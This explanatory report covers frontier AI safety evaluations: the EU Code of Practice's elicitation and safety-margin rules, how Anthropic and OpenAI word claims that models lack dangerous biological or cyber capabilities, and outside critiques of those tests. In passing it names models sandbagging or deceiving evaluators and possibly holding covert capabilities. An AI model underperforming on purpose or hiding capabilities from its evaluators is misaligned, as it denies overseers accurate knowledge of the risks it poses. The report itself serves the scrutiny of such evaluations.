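The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, between the two releases. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives developers a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and the official English text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

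The Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both missed capability and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples include more computing power during tests, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant attackers, and must give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. The standard for evaluators' skill is close to Shah and colleagues' standard of a motivated attacker, but less demanding than Barnett and Thiergart's rule that evaluators must be better than attackers.

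Developers must also set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and keep a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that testing missed, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so developers have to justify the one they choose. Under this rule, a company in Anthropic's position would have to explain whether 2.53 is far enough below 2.8.

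A developer's report to the EU's AI Office must state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for safety would no longer hold. These are defeaters, declared in advance. The developer must update the report if the argument is materially undermined, for example by:

- new tools, further training or more computing at run time
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
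- a significant advance in evaluation methods

If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities have not changed.

These rules suit hosted models better, because a developer who reassesses an open model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. An open release can also exempt other developers' models from the Code's security commitment, which doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one with public weights.

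The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, to models placed on the market from that date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information and access to models, order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and that the AI Office will usually begin with technical discussions. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, an amending law, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The law left enforcement for general-purpose models in place.

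### How companies word absence claims in late 2026

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says this version places less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. Anthropic's recent system cards separate two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one.

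| Model | What the company concludes | Basis for wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Cannot rule out ASL-3; rules out ASL-4 | Safeguards for the lower threshold, inability for the higher |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Does not reach High, even after worst-case training | Inability and small added risk |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | Has CB-1; judged below CB-2, less clearly than earlier models | Safeguards for CB-1, inability for CB-2 |
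| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Has CB-1; judged below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Reaches Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards |

Anthropic has stopped arguing that its strongest models cannot help with known weapons, but still claims they cannot help with new ones. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic called that claim "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was similarly cautious in the September card and kept the same biological safeguards. These cards come closer to stating probabilities, as Goemans and colleagues suggested for later versions of their template.

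Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. A capability found in Mythos is therefore also present in the weights behind Fable, and Anthropic has to show that Fable's users can't get past the safeguards to reach it.

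In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low risk. As with gpt-oss and o3, an error in the assessment of the earlier model would carry over to the later one. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than it believes among the limitations.

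OpenAI has dropped the inability claim for its strongest models in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and added monitoring for all its agents based on the model. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold and announced its release with stronger protections. Because OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, it had time to restrict the model before the finding was certain.

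### Whether the published results support the claims

Shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. Many of the scores looked high, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies elicited too little capability and published too little for outsiders to judge how much they had missed. Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4.

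The criticism about elicitation affects the two decisions differently. If Anthropic's biology tests missed some of Opus 4's capability, that would strengthen the case for ASL-3 safeguards but weaken the claims that Sonnet 4 was below ASL-3 and Opus 4 below ASL-4. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss was entirely that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, but the company had addressed the criticism more directly by fine-tuning the model for harm.

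The companies address some of these points in their own documents. Anthropic says it withholds certain thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but gives its full assessment to outside testing partners. It also concedes that it is unsure how help in a trial translates into real-world help, and uses a probabilistic model to estimate this. Wallace and colleagues say their paper was not meant to settle the risk level of gpt-oss, which also depended on threat models and safeguards. They consider poor performance on the cybersecurity tests a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for an attack.

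A company has good reason to keep a biology test confidential, but it can still state in general terms what result would have changed its decision. Anthropic did so for several tests of Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025, and only Anthropic had reported a human trial. By November, the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) was comparing eight companies' methods with the Code's elicitation rule, which gives outsiders a common standard for this part of the complaint.

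A later outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model is probably below CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. Much of it came from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. On one automated biology task, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources. At the reviewers' quoted wages of $150 to $250 an hour, the labour alone would have cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though the model also had access to a graphics processor.

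AISI's cyber agents were still solving new tasks at 50 million tokens. Performance on biology tasks may level off sooner, but CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that could easily afford more than $50. The reviewers ask Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current limit. They also want an independent group to examine the unpublished evidence, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.
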